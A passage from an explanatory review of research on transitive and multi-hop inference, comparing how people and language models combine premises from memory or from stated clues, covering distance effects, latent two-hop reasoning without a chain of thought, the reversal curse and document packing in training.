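If someone steps through the premises, gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and never guesses, their accuracy is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of steps, so it falls with distance.

| Symbolic distance | Comparing places on a scale | Stepping through the premises |
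|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 81% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 66% |

If people guessed between the two items whenever a step failed, the last figure would be 83 per cent, but accuracy would still fall with distance. Russin and colleagues use different noise assumptions, including a limit on the number of steps, and also find opposite trends for comparison and chaining. They also predict a difference in speed, since a comparison takes the same time at any distance, while chaining takes longer as the number of steps grows.

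Psychologists call the rise in accuracy the symbolic distance effect and have found it in many species. Berens and Bird's volunteers showed it when comparing wall textures. Russin and colleagues know of no study in which a non-human animal showed the reverse.

The effect doesn't show what the scale measures. Kumaran and Ludwig (2013) note in *Transitivity performance, relational hierarchy knowledge and awareness* that either simple associative learning or knowledge of the order can produce it. According to *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance*, every vertebrate species tested, including fish, makes transitive choices. Comparing two values, whether ranks or records of reward, explains most of these results more simply than logical deduction does.

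### The same people use both methods

In Russin and colleagues' first experiment, 40 adults learned some aliens' preferences among seven everyday objects. On each of 100 training trials, they chose between two objects that were next to each other in the aliens' order of preference and found out whether they were right. Most trials also showed clues, which were pairs of pictures with an arrow pointing to the preferred object.

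Everyone then took two tests. The memory test used the seven familiar objects, and grey boxes covered the clues. The clue test used new objects and displayed all the clues needed to rank them. Each extra unit of distance raised the odds of a correct answer by about a third on the memory test but cut them by about a third on the clue test (p < 0.001 for both).

On the clue test, people also took longer to respond for the most distant pair (about 15 seconds) than for neighbouring objects (about 5 seconds). On the memory test, they took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds, with no reliable effect of distance.

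Individual results varied a lot. Only 22 of the 40 people showed both accuracy trends, though 39 answered more slowly at greater distances on the clue test. Each person answered only 40 questions per test, so some of this variation is probably noise. People had also learned from the instructions to combine clues, and had practiced it. The experiment therefore shows that people can step through premises, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

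People seem to have moved from one method to the other during training. In the first half, they made more mistakes on questions that took more steps to answer from the clues. In the second half, the number of steps made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy on the occasional trials with covered clues rose from 53 to 86 per cent over the course of training. People had apparently built up a memory of the order while they could still see the clues.

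### When the premises contradict what people know

If people can use both methods, the two can give different answers. Russin and colleagues tested this by showing the trained objects with clues that reversed the trained order. People followed the clues on 72.5 per cent of trials, but less often at longer distances. That fits the account, because a longer distance makes the chain harder to complete and the remembered order easier to read.

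A second experiment used knowledge people already had. Each question presented eight statements about the weights of nine animals, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. Forty-nine people saw true statements. Another 50 saw statements that followed a shuffled order, so answering from what they knew about the animals' real weights would be wrong half the time.

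With true statements, accuracy rose with distance but response times did not, whereas with shuffled statements, accuracy fell with distance and people took longer. The researchers had excluded 17 people from the shuffled group and one from the other group for answering at chance, but the differences between the conditions remained significant when they included them.

Psychologists call the influence of prior belief on reasoning a content effect. Russin and colleagues attribute it to competition between a quick comparison and a slower chain of reasoning. This would explain why time limits make people more likely to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. However, people also accept such arguments when they take their time and reason aloud, so belief may interfere with the reasoning steps themselves.

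### Distance effects in neural networks

Russin and colleagues ran similar tests on small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They trained ten networks to solve ranking problems by writing out steps, then trained them further on one fixed order. When the networks answered from memory, they were more accurate on pairs farther apart in the ranking, but when they had to use new premises, they were less accurate on such pairs. Pairs farther apart also required more written steps.

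This result comes partly from how the researchers trained the networks, which was to reason step by step. It also depends on the kind of steps. When the researchers taught networks to write each new conclusion rather than copy out the premises, distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps than close ones.

The tests of existing language models are more informative, since nobody had trained these models for the task. The researchers tested 22 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For the memory test, they asked about familiar rankings, such as countries by population. For the clue test, they assigned heights to 11 people with common first names and gave the models the ten comparisons between people adjacent in height.

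Four models did no better than chance on the familiar rankings. When the other 18 answered directly, the accuracy of 15 rose with distance on familiar rankings and fell with distance on new ones. The fall is notable because a direct answer comes from a single forward pass, and Russin and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of layers may limit how many steps a model can complete in one pass.

Earlier studies reported the ordinary distance effect in language models that received the premises in context. One possible reason is that some models do better on items near the ends of a list, and distant pairs are more likely to include those items. Russin and colleagues reduced this problem by asking only about the seven items in the middle.

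The researchers then let the models write a chain of thought, cut it off at various lengths up to 1,024 tokens, and made them answer. In 18 of 19 models, new rankings required more reasoning text than familiar ones, and distant pairs in a new ranking required more than close ones. The text required is the amount a model needed to get near its best accuracy, which may be less than it would have written without the cutoff.

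The models showed content effects too. The researchers tested each of the 22 models on five familiar rankings, giving 110 pairings of model and ranking. In 81 pairings, the model was more accurate when the premises agreed with the real order than when they reversed it. In 98, the model's accuracy on reversed premises improved as it wrote more.

### Disabling one method at a time

To find out whether the methods use different mechanisms, Russin and colleagues looked for a direction in the networks' internal activity along which items lined up in the learned order. Erasing it made the small networks much worse at answering from memory but left their step-by-step reasoning largely intact. The researchers also tested attention heads, which are components that bring in information from elsewhere in the text. Disabling the heads that drew most on the relevant premises during reasoning impaired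 reasoning from the premises but left answers from memory unchanged.

Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, showed the same pattern when the researchers disabled 32 of its 4,096 heads. Reasoning may be less localised than this result suggests. Disabling only 16 heads impaired Qwen's reasoning for just one of the three rankings tested. In another set of the small networks, disabling random heads impaired reasoning about as much as disabling the chosen ones.

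There are rough parallels in the brain. Damage to the hippocampus impaired rats' inferences about learned orders, and a 1999 study found that patients with prefrontal damage could not put names in order from scrambled premises. The networks may also explain why midazolam, a drug that impaired people's memory, improved some of their transitive choices. When the researchers disabled the chosen heads during training on a fixed order, the networks learned that order better but became worse at reasoning about new ones. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning had been solving the training problems, which left less for slow learning to do. However, when no heads were disabled, reasoning did not consistently harm memory across the training settings they tried.

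Russin and colleagues argue that the choice between methods depends on what the learner has encountered. Storing an order is worthwhile if it keeps coming up, whereas stepping through premises works for any order. They trained small networks on 100 orders and varied how often each one appeared. The networks did well from memory and badly on new premises when a few orders dominated, and the reverse was true when all the orders were equally common. Between these two extremes, the same network could do both.

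### Can people infer an order they don't know they have learned?

People can answer without working through the premises and still know exactly why they gave that answer. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether people can also answer without knowing the order.

*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes an experiment in which Greene and colleagues told people only to learn by trial and error, much as an animal would. The participants still reliably chose B over D. In this and similar studies, some people made correct inferences but showed no awareness of the order on a questionnaire afterwards.

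Kumaran and Ludwig suspected that the questionnaires missed something. They taught 30 people the order of eight pictures of galaxies by showing them neighbouring pairs. They told half to choose the "older" galaxy and half to choose the "correct" one, and otherwise treated the two groups identically.

| | Told to choose "older" | Told to choose "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained pairs, last test block | 94% | 92% |
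| Untrained pairs, last test block | 98% | 73% |
| Recalled the whole order perfectly | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Using "older" instead of "correct" made a large difference to inference but almost none to memory for the premises. "Older" implies a ranking, whereas with "correct" the right answer could depend on which two pictures appear together.

In the group told to choose the "correct" galaxy, scores on a standard 12-point awareness questionnaire did not correlate with inference (0.0). But when Kumaran and Ludwig asked people to put the galaxies in order and measured how far each was from its true position, people who ordered them more accurately also tended to do better at inference (a correlation of 0.63). Someone could therefore look unaware on the questionnaire while knowing a good deal about the order.

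This weakens the earlier claims but doesn't refute them, and Kumaran and Ludwig accept that inference without such knowledge may well be possible. Their own measure is also imperfect, because people arranged the galaxies after the experiment and could have worked out the order then, from the same vague preferences that had guided their choices.

Both groups were also more accurate when the two galaxies were farther apart in the order. The people told to choose the "older" galaxy mostly knew the order and could reproduce it, yet their answers had the pattern expected from comparing positions on a scale.

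### Combining words that people did not consciously see

A more direct way to rule out conscious reasoning is to hide a premise. Henke, Reber and Duss (2013), in *Integrating Events Across Levels of Consciousness*, showed 60 students pairs of unrelated German words. In an English version of the design, one pair might be "tree desk" and another "desk fish". One pair stayed on the screen for 3.5 seconds. The other flashed 12 times over 6 seconds, for 17 milliseconds each time, between patterns of dots that made it hard to see. Between 1 and 13 other pairs separated the two.

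After a one-minute break, the students saw "tree fish" and judged whether the words fitted together in meaning. They said yes to 38 per cent of such pairs, compared with 36 per cent of pairs with no bridge item (p = 0.025). It made no difference which pair had been hidden or how many other pairs came between. The students did not answer faster when there was a bridge item.

The researchers later checked whether the hidden words were invisible by flashing more pairs and asking the students whether each matched a visible pair shown immediately afterwards. The two groups scored 51 and 50 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers had excluded two students who did fairly well on this check and one who reported seeing letters. Students who did better on the check did not show a larger effect.

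Some students may still have glimpsed a word, since a score near chance doesn't rule that out. For students who saw the visible pair first, the check could not show whether they had recognised the bridge item, because both possible answers contained it. The effect was also only two percentage points, so independent replication matters more than it would for a large effect.

Other experiments from the same group are consistent with this result. In *Unconscious relational inference recruits the hippocampus* (2012), Reber and colleagues hid both pairs, such as "winter red" and "red computer". Hippocampal activity while people processed the overlapping pairs predicted their later judgements. According to *Role of hippocampus in unconscious memories*, from ZNZ News, amnesic patients did worse than healthy people on a task that required learning relations between hidden words.

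Such effects could also arise from priming, in which processing something once makes it easier to process later. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* acknowledges that priming alone might explain its findings with hidden faces and occupations, but favours true relational memory. Priming is a less obvious explanation for the "tree fish" result, because the students had already seen all the test words, whether or not there was a bridge item.

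Even if the effect is genuine, judging that two words seem to go together requires much less than answering a two-hop question. *Detecting Analogies Unconsciously* comes a little closer, reporting that people more often said two new words fitted together if the words were related in the same way as a hidden pair they had seen earlier. So people may pick up a type of relation unconsciously, but this doesn't show that they can use one relation and then another to reach a specific answer.

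The experiment also doesn't show when the students combined the pairs. Henke and colleagues say this could have happened during learning or at the test. If it happened at the test, the students' brains may have gone through a series of steps without the students being aware of them.

### Inferring a hidden rule

Geometry may also support inferences that don't involve rank. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and language models a task with four made-up words, each with a correct response of "left" or "right". The correct responses to all four words reversed at unannounced moments. Someone who discovers the change from one word can infer that the other three have changed too, instead of relearning each one.

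Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if first responses to a second word after a reversal were right more often than chance. People showed inference more often than the models did. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, showed it in about 16 per cent of sessions. The gap between people and models may be somewhat inflated, because Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 people for scoring below 80 per cent overall but did not apply that rule to the models.

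The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the current hidden rule from these models' internal activity for two of the words, and tested it on the other two. It was correct 85 per cent of the time in sessions with inference and 75 per cent in sessions without. The models represented the words themselves about equally well in both, so the difference was specific to the rule.

Zeng and Wang tested whether this geometry helps produce the inference by training the models to represent the rule consistently across situations, without training them to predict the responses. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43 per cent. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the training used labels for the rule, response and outcome, so it may have taught the models something about the task as well as changing the geometry.

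The comparison with the brain is less direct, because Zeng and Wang recorded only people's responses and took the brain's geometry from earlier recordings of hippocampal cells by Courellis and colleagues. Those recordings also showed a more consistent representation of the rule when people made the inference. Unlike the brain, the models already represented the rule strongly before the next word appeared, perhaps because the whole history of the task was in their context.

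### What "without steps" can mean

"Without steps" can mean that the person isn't aware of any steps or that the brain doesn't carry out a series of operations during the test. Either can be true without the other. People who can recite an order may still answer by directly comparing two positions in it. In the REMERGE model, retrieval moves from one memory to the next, but the model doesn't require the person to be aware of this.

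There is good evidence that people who have learned an order can answer questions about it without working through a series of steps. The evidence that people can make inferences without awareness is weaker, and the evidence that they can do so without either awareness or steps is weaker still. Hiding a premise makes conscious reasoning unlikely but doesn't show how the brain joined the words. A distance effect is evidence about the method people used, but not about whether they were aware of it.

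The same distinction applies to a language model that answers without a chain of thought. It writes no steps, but its layers run in sequence and could still carry out several. When its accuracy falls with distance, it may be carrying out these steps internally and failing more often as their number grows.

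## Do language models combine facts learned in separate documents?

Language models can combine facts they learned in separate documents without writing out any steps, but how well they do depends heavily on how they learned the facts. In experiments with invented people, four models learned every fact and still did no better than chance at combining them. Models do much better with real facts, and one model from the second half of 2026 seems able to follow chains of four or five facts.

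### Two invented facts, learned apart

Balesni and colleagues wrote four questions for each of their 693 sets of facts. Two were one-hop questions, one about the marriage and one about the birthplace. The other two were versions of the two-hop question, one answered directly and one answered in steps. They phrased each question in 30 ways so that the models would learn the fact rather than one particular wording. The 68,580 training examples covered all four questions from the 450 practice sets but only the one-hop questions from the 243 test sets.

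They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, two small models with public weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four learned the individual facts and could usually answer the new two-hop questions if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance.

In the two open models, the correct city was about as probable throughout training as a city taken from another question. Llama performed at chance whether or not its training included two-hop questions, although removing the worked examples made it worse at answering in steps.

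In the terms of memory research, joining during learning had failed, since training had not left a usable link from Russ to Showing. Chaining at the test had also failed, since the forward pass had not connected the two facts when the question required both.

### Two attempts to force the connection

One possible obstacle is the layer in which the model stores each fact, because the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first. If training placed facts at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues point out that if order were the only problem, accuracy should then be around 50 per cent.

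They tried to fix the order in Llama by training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions and went through the whole sequence twice. The correct answers became slightly more probable but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made Llama worse at recalling single facts and at reasoning in steps, so the test did not perfectly isolate the effect of the order.

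The researchers also tried to train Llama to represent Hay's name internally while processing a question about Russ's spouse. They added a training signal at block 10 of the model's 32 blocks, on the last token of the words describing the spouse. One version rewarded activity that predicted the name, and the other rewarded activity that resembled the model's own representation of the name.

Llama learned to do this for the people in its practice questions but not for those in the test, and its two-hop answers did not improve. The intervention rewarded Llama for finding the bridge item but not for using it to look up the city.

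### Facts in the same document or prompt

Llama did better than chance when each training document stated both facts, one straight after the other. This could be silent reasoning, but Balesni and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that Llama learned a direct link from Russ to Showing. Putting the facts in separate documents is meant to prevent this. If Llama did learn such a link, it joined the facts during learning, but largely because the document's writer had already put them together.

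Other text between the two facts can weaken the effect. Details about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the correct city remained more probable than the shuffled ones. Related facts in real documents are often much farther apart. Training systems also often pack several short documents into one sequence, so the boundary between one document and two is not always clear.

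Llama also beat chance without extra training when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in random order with those of ten other sets. This shows that Llama can sometimes connect two facts silently, but not that it can do so when it has to retrieve them from its weights.

### One new fact and one old one

The strongest evidence from these experiments comes from pairs in which only one fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created Nadia's favourite language. Llama had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. No document could have mentioned both Nadia and Odersky, because the researchers made Nadia up.

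They built 17 sets of about 20 new facts each and trained Llama on one set at a time, with no two-hop practice. Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, and answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. If recalling the new fact and recalling the old one are independent, Llama had both facts for about 64 per cent of the questions. By this rough calculation, it combined them in just under a third of those cases.

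Results varied a lot between types of fact. In every set, the invented fact was the first hop, so the experiment doesn't show whether Llama could start from an old fact and finish with a new one.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that this worked when combining two invented facts had failed. In their preliminary tests, the number of paraphrases, the number of passes through the training data and the size of each training step did not explain the difference.

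### Facts that models already know

Testing models on real facts avoids the artificial training but makes it easier for them to get the right answer without reasoning, which Balesni and colleagues call a spurious success. They use "spurious failure" for the opposite problem, when an unnatural experiment makes a model look less capable than it is.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude correct answers reached through shortcuts. Their dataset, SOCRATES, leaves out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, and questions that a model could answer by guessing or from a partial match. The best models, from the generation of GPT-4o, combined facts 80 per cent of the time when the bridge item that linked the facts was a country, but only 5 per cent of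 the time when it was a year.

Many questions in a later dataset link facts through a number. One question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Other questions use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by year. Few documents would discuss both Tesla's death and radon. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

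GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of the three-hop questions. Two models from 2025 did much better, especially when the prompt included filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question.

| Model and question | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |
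| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. Neither adds any information, but both give the model more computation before it answers, because it processes every extra token through all its layers. Unlike in a chain of thought, the model doesn't choose the extra text, so it can't write down the bridge item and read it back.

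On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the single-fact questions and 96.8 per cent of the chains when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge was not the main problem, at least for that model. Models were better at adding up several remembered numbers than at following a chain of the same length, which suggests that recalling several facts at once is easier than using one fact to find the next.

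The Gemini figures are less certain than the others. Google's model had no setting to turn off its reasoning, so the test used a workaround and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. There was still an estimated chance of slightly under 10 per cent that hidden reasoning had substantially raised the scores.

### The same chains, from memory or from the prompt

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared remembered facts with facts in the prompt. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. A chain might link *Jaws* to its director, and the director to the year he was born. They tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off, and used a chain to test a model's memory only if the model could answer a question about each fact in the chain.

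The prompt version used invented names for everything in the chain, so that memory couldn't help. It also included 16 other chains with the same relations, so that a model had to follow the right chain from its start. The table shows the range across the three models discussed most, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families.

| Facts in the chain | From memory | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
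| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 12% at most | Falls with each added fact |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% |

At two hops, these models lose between a third and two-thirds of the answers just because the facts are in their weights rather than in the prompt. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that models could also use what they had learned in training, accuracy at six hops rose to between 36 and 71 per cent.

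The memory scores may be somewhat too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked non-neighbouring items, but a document can mention two items together even if Wikidata doesn't link them. For example, any biography of Steven Spielberg is likely to mention both *Jaws* and 1946, his birth year.

Models can also fail to combine facts that are in the prompt. In the same study, models received a list of links among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. The three main models could name a point directly linked to a starting point 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Finding a point two links away is harder than following a chain of named relations, because the model has to search several branches and rule out the direct neighbours.

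### Why small base models fail with facts in plain sight

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found much weaker performance on what may be the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then pairs each person with a new person born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

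Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on a trillion tokens. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat guessing, with about 50 per cent accuracy. This advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. With that much text in between, the transformers could still recall a birth year stated directly in the prompt at least 99.5 per cent of the time, so their difficulty was in following the link between statements.

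ImplicitHop's models score 100 per cent on two facts in a prompt, while the models Allen-Zhu tested barely beat a guess. Training is probably the main reason. Allen-Zhu tested base models, which have only been through pretraining. The ImplicitHop models have a reasoning mode that the researchers had to turn off. Training a model to reason in steps gives it a lot of practice at following links between facts in its context, and some of that skill may remain when it answers directly. Many of the ImplicitHop models are also much larger, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters in the full set of 15.

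The Llama model that Balesni and colleagues tested falls between the two. It has 8 billion parameters, like Allen-Zhu's largest models, but it had finished its training and beat chance with facts in the prompt. According to Allen-Zhu, its close relative Llama-3.1-8B was pretrained on about 15 times as many tokens. These comparisons don't separate the effects of size, amount of data and later training, but they suggest that models have to learn to follow a link between two facts, even when both are in the prompt.

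Allen-Zhu thinks this skill is hard to add after pretraining, and recommends including simple two-hop examples early on.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are already out of date. Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop questions and told two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, to give the answer as their first token. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 attempts per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

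One group of questions shows what happens as the chain gets longer. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's international airport is named after the inventor, and the questions differ in how they identify that city.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
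| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage at most roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

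Astra could still have skipped some steps. Few major airports are named after inventors, so a model might identify the right one from the approximate region alone. It could also have guessed the element. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves seven likely elements, so a guess would be right about 14 per cent of the time. Four correct answers out of 20 on the longest version are therefore weak evidence that Astra followed the whole chain. Its perfect score on the Belgrade version and its 70 per cent on the Danube version are much harder to explain this way.

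Broader tests also found a large improvement. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks without letting them write out their reasoning. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers' median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

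*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The improvement was especially clear on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including following chains of look-ups. The estimate is rough because Astra scored 98 per cent or more on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which leaves few questions hard enough to locate its limit. Its true horizon could be between 8 minutes and an hour.

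Subramani suspects that Astra's architecture, reportedly a looped transformer, helps. In a looped transformer, information goes through some layers more than once before the model produces a token, which would give the model another chance to look up a fact after finding the bridge item. However, the machine-learning writer Raschka treats the reports about Astra as rumours.

### What explains the differences?

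The experiments differ in how well they rule out the two main ways a model can succeed without combining facts, which are learning a direct link in training and guessing correctly.

| Test | Could the two ends of the chain have met in training? | Could a guess succeed? | Correct without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts in separate documents | No | At a known chance rate | Chance |
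| One invented and one real fact | No | At a known chance rate | About 20% |
| SOCRATES | Unlikely | Rarely | 5% with years, 80% with countries |
| Chains through ages, atomic numbers and awards | Unlikely | Less than 5% of the time | 60% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| ImplicitHop, from memory | Yes, in some chains | Depends on the relation | 37–64% |

Spurious successes can't explain the whole pattern. If they did, scores would fall steadily as the controls got stricter, but models did well on some of the carefully controlled questions. Their failure to combine two invented facts therefore needs a separate explanation.

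The same failure occurs with facts learned during pretraining, when models learn most real facts, so fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to explain it. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97 per cent of the single-fact questions but only about 1 per cent of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Increasing the size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

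Karmim and colleagues then added text that combined facts about some of the people, for example by stating the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. After fine-tuning on questions about three-quarters of these people, the models correctly answered up to 78 per cent of the two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. For people whose facts had never been combined, the models correctly answered at most 2 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

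The bridge item may matter most. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a separate synthetic test in which a standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions if the bridge item had never appeared in a two-hop training example. Hay is such an item, since training never included a two-hop question that went through it. But Scala had probably appeared as a bridge many times in Llama's training, because ordinary text often refers to a language indirectly and then adds something about it, even though Llama had only just learned about Nadia.

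This could also explain the SOCRATES results. Writers often refer to a country indirectly and then name its capital or leader, but they less often refer to a year indirectly and then give a fact about it. Nobody has shown that this is why years are harder, and questions about countries and years may differ in other ways.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two, three and four hops. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers they needed grew linearly. A large model trained on much of the internet has more training data and more layers than these small models, which fits the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

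Astra was tested on facts about rivers, capitals and airports, which are covered in a great deal of text. Its scores show that a model can combine well-known facts, such as those linking Ulm to an element, without writing out the intermediate steps. The same model might still be unable to combine lesser-known facts, such as those linking Russ to Showing.

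## Does ordinary training join separately learned facts in a model's weights?

Ordinary training can join separately learned facts, but mostly by changing the same internal representation many times. A single training step has no reliable equivalent of integrative encoding, in which the brain reactivates the memory of an earlier fact while learning a new one and stores the two together.

### What one training step changes

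To learn "Hay was born in Showing", a model reads "Hay was born in" and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss measures how bad the prediction was:

loss = −log(probability of "Showing")

The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates how each weight affected the loss, then changes the weights slightly to lower it. It doesn't retrieve the earlier document about Russ. Linking Russ with Showing wouldn't improve this prediction anyway, because the sentence doesn't mention Russ.

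The same change might still happen to improve the answer to a question about Russ. A simplified model shows when this would happen. Suppose a grid of weights, W, turns a pattern of internal activity, h, into a score for each token. One training step changes the weights by:

change in W = η × e × hᵀ

Here η sets the size of the step, and e is the error. For "Showing", the error is 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and for any other token it is minus that token's probability. If another prompt later produces the activity h′, its scores will have changed by:

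change in scores = η × e × (h · h′)

The term h · h′ measures how much the two patterns overlap. Suppose there are ten possible cities, and training has raised Showing's score 5 points above the others when the model reads "Hay was born in". The benefit to another prompt depends on the overlap:

| Overlap with the activity for "Hay was born in" | Probability of Showing |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94% |
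| Half | 58% |
| One-fifth | 23% |
| None | 10% |

A real model has many layers, but the same rule applies to the weights in each. So training on the birthplace sentence helps the model answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" only if the question produces the activity that "Hay" produced, in the layers that the training step changed. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" doesn't ensure this, because it taught the model to produce "Hay", whereas the birthplace sentence changed what the model does after reading "Hay".

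Putting both sentences in the same batch (the group of texts used for one training step) doesn't join the facts, because training computes each text's contribution separately and then combines the contributions.

However, a training step could resemble integrative encoding if reading "Hay" also activated information about Russ. That information would then be part of h, so the step would also strengthen its connection to "Showing".

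### Why "Hay" doesn't bring back Russ

For this to happen, the model has to get from Hay to Russ, but "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it only to get from Russ to Hay. A model that has learned to recall the second of two items from the first often can't recall the first from the second. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes this well-known failure, which researchers call the reversal curse after a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues.

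The usual remedy is to add reversed versions of the training text. The problem is probably smaller for real couples than for invented ones, because different documents about a real couple mention their names in different orders.

This resembles what Wong and colleagues found in rats. After 32 pairings of the sound and the light, the light no longer seemed to remind the rats of the sound. In both cases, learning in one direction seems to prevent the recall of what was learned earlier, which integrative encoding needs.

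The parallel is limited because the rats apparently had backward recall after 8 pairings and lost it with more training, whereas a model that predicts the next token learns in the forward direction from the first example. So there is no obvious reason why less training would help the model recall Russ from Hay.

The rats could also still chain the memories at the test, from the sound to the light to the shock. The path from Russ to Hay to Showing runs forwards in the same way, yet the models that Balesni and colleagues tested couldn't follow it without writing out the steps. The reversal curse may explain why training didn't join the facts, but not why the models couldn't connect them in a forward pass.

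The comparison suggests an experiment in which researchers could first teach a model "Hay is married to Russ", then teach it that Hay was born in Showing. If the model can revive old facts during training, putting Hay's name before Russ's in the first fact should make it more likely to link Russ with Showing.

### Keeping the earlier document in view

Training can also make an earlier document available in the model's context. When several documents are packed into one training sequence and the model can attend across the boundaries between them, it can use earlier documents while learning from later ones.

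Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested whether this helps. They trained small language models on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned them to answer questions that require more than one article. They packed together articles that the dataset listed for the same question, some of them irrelevant. Except where the table says otherwise, they made new combinations for every epoch, or pass through the data. These are the results for one model, Gemma 2 2B, on one set of questions:

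| Training sequences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One article | 58.6% |
| Two articles | 63.7% |
| Four articles | 64.6% |
| Ten articles | 57.7% |
| Two articles, with no attention between them | 61.2% |
| Two articles, with the same pairs in the same order every epoch | 57.0% |
| Two articles, with the same pairs but reshuffled order | 61.2% |

Packing two articles together helped most when the model could attend from one to the other. With a larger batch, packing without this attention barely helped (60.3 per cent, against 60.1 per cent for single articles). Increasing the batch size without packing made little difference, as we would expect if texts in a batch contribute separately.

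Learning two premises on the same day seemed to help people join them, even in separate sessions. For these models, placing two articles close together in training seems to help mainly when both are in the same sequence.

But the higher scores may have causes other than better joining. Before answering, the models wrote out the articles they remembered, so they didn't have to combine the facts silently. Packing two articles into each sequence also raised the share of recalled titles that were relevant from 66 to 71 per cent, which would improve the answers even if the model stored every article separately. And because Prato and colleagues trained each model until its loss stopped falling, the model with two articles per sequence processed about 1.9 million documents, compared with 1.6 million for the model with one.

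After training that always paired the same articles in the same order, the model got an article's content wrong 33 per cent of the time when it recalled the title correctly, compared with 16 per cent after training on single articles. It may have come to depend on the neighbouring article to recall the content.

### Orders learned from neighbouring pairs

Training can join facts without reviving either of them if both facts change a representation that the later question also uses. Rankings are the simplest example. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on seven images with a fixed order, A to G. The network saw two neighbours at a time and had to pick the higher-ranked one. The context contained only unrelated images with random labels, so the network had to store the order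 in its weights.

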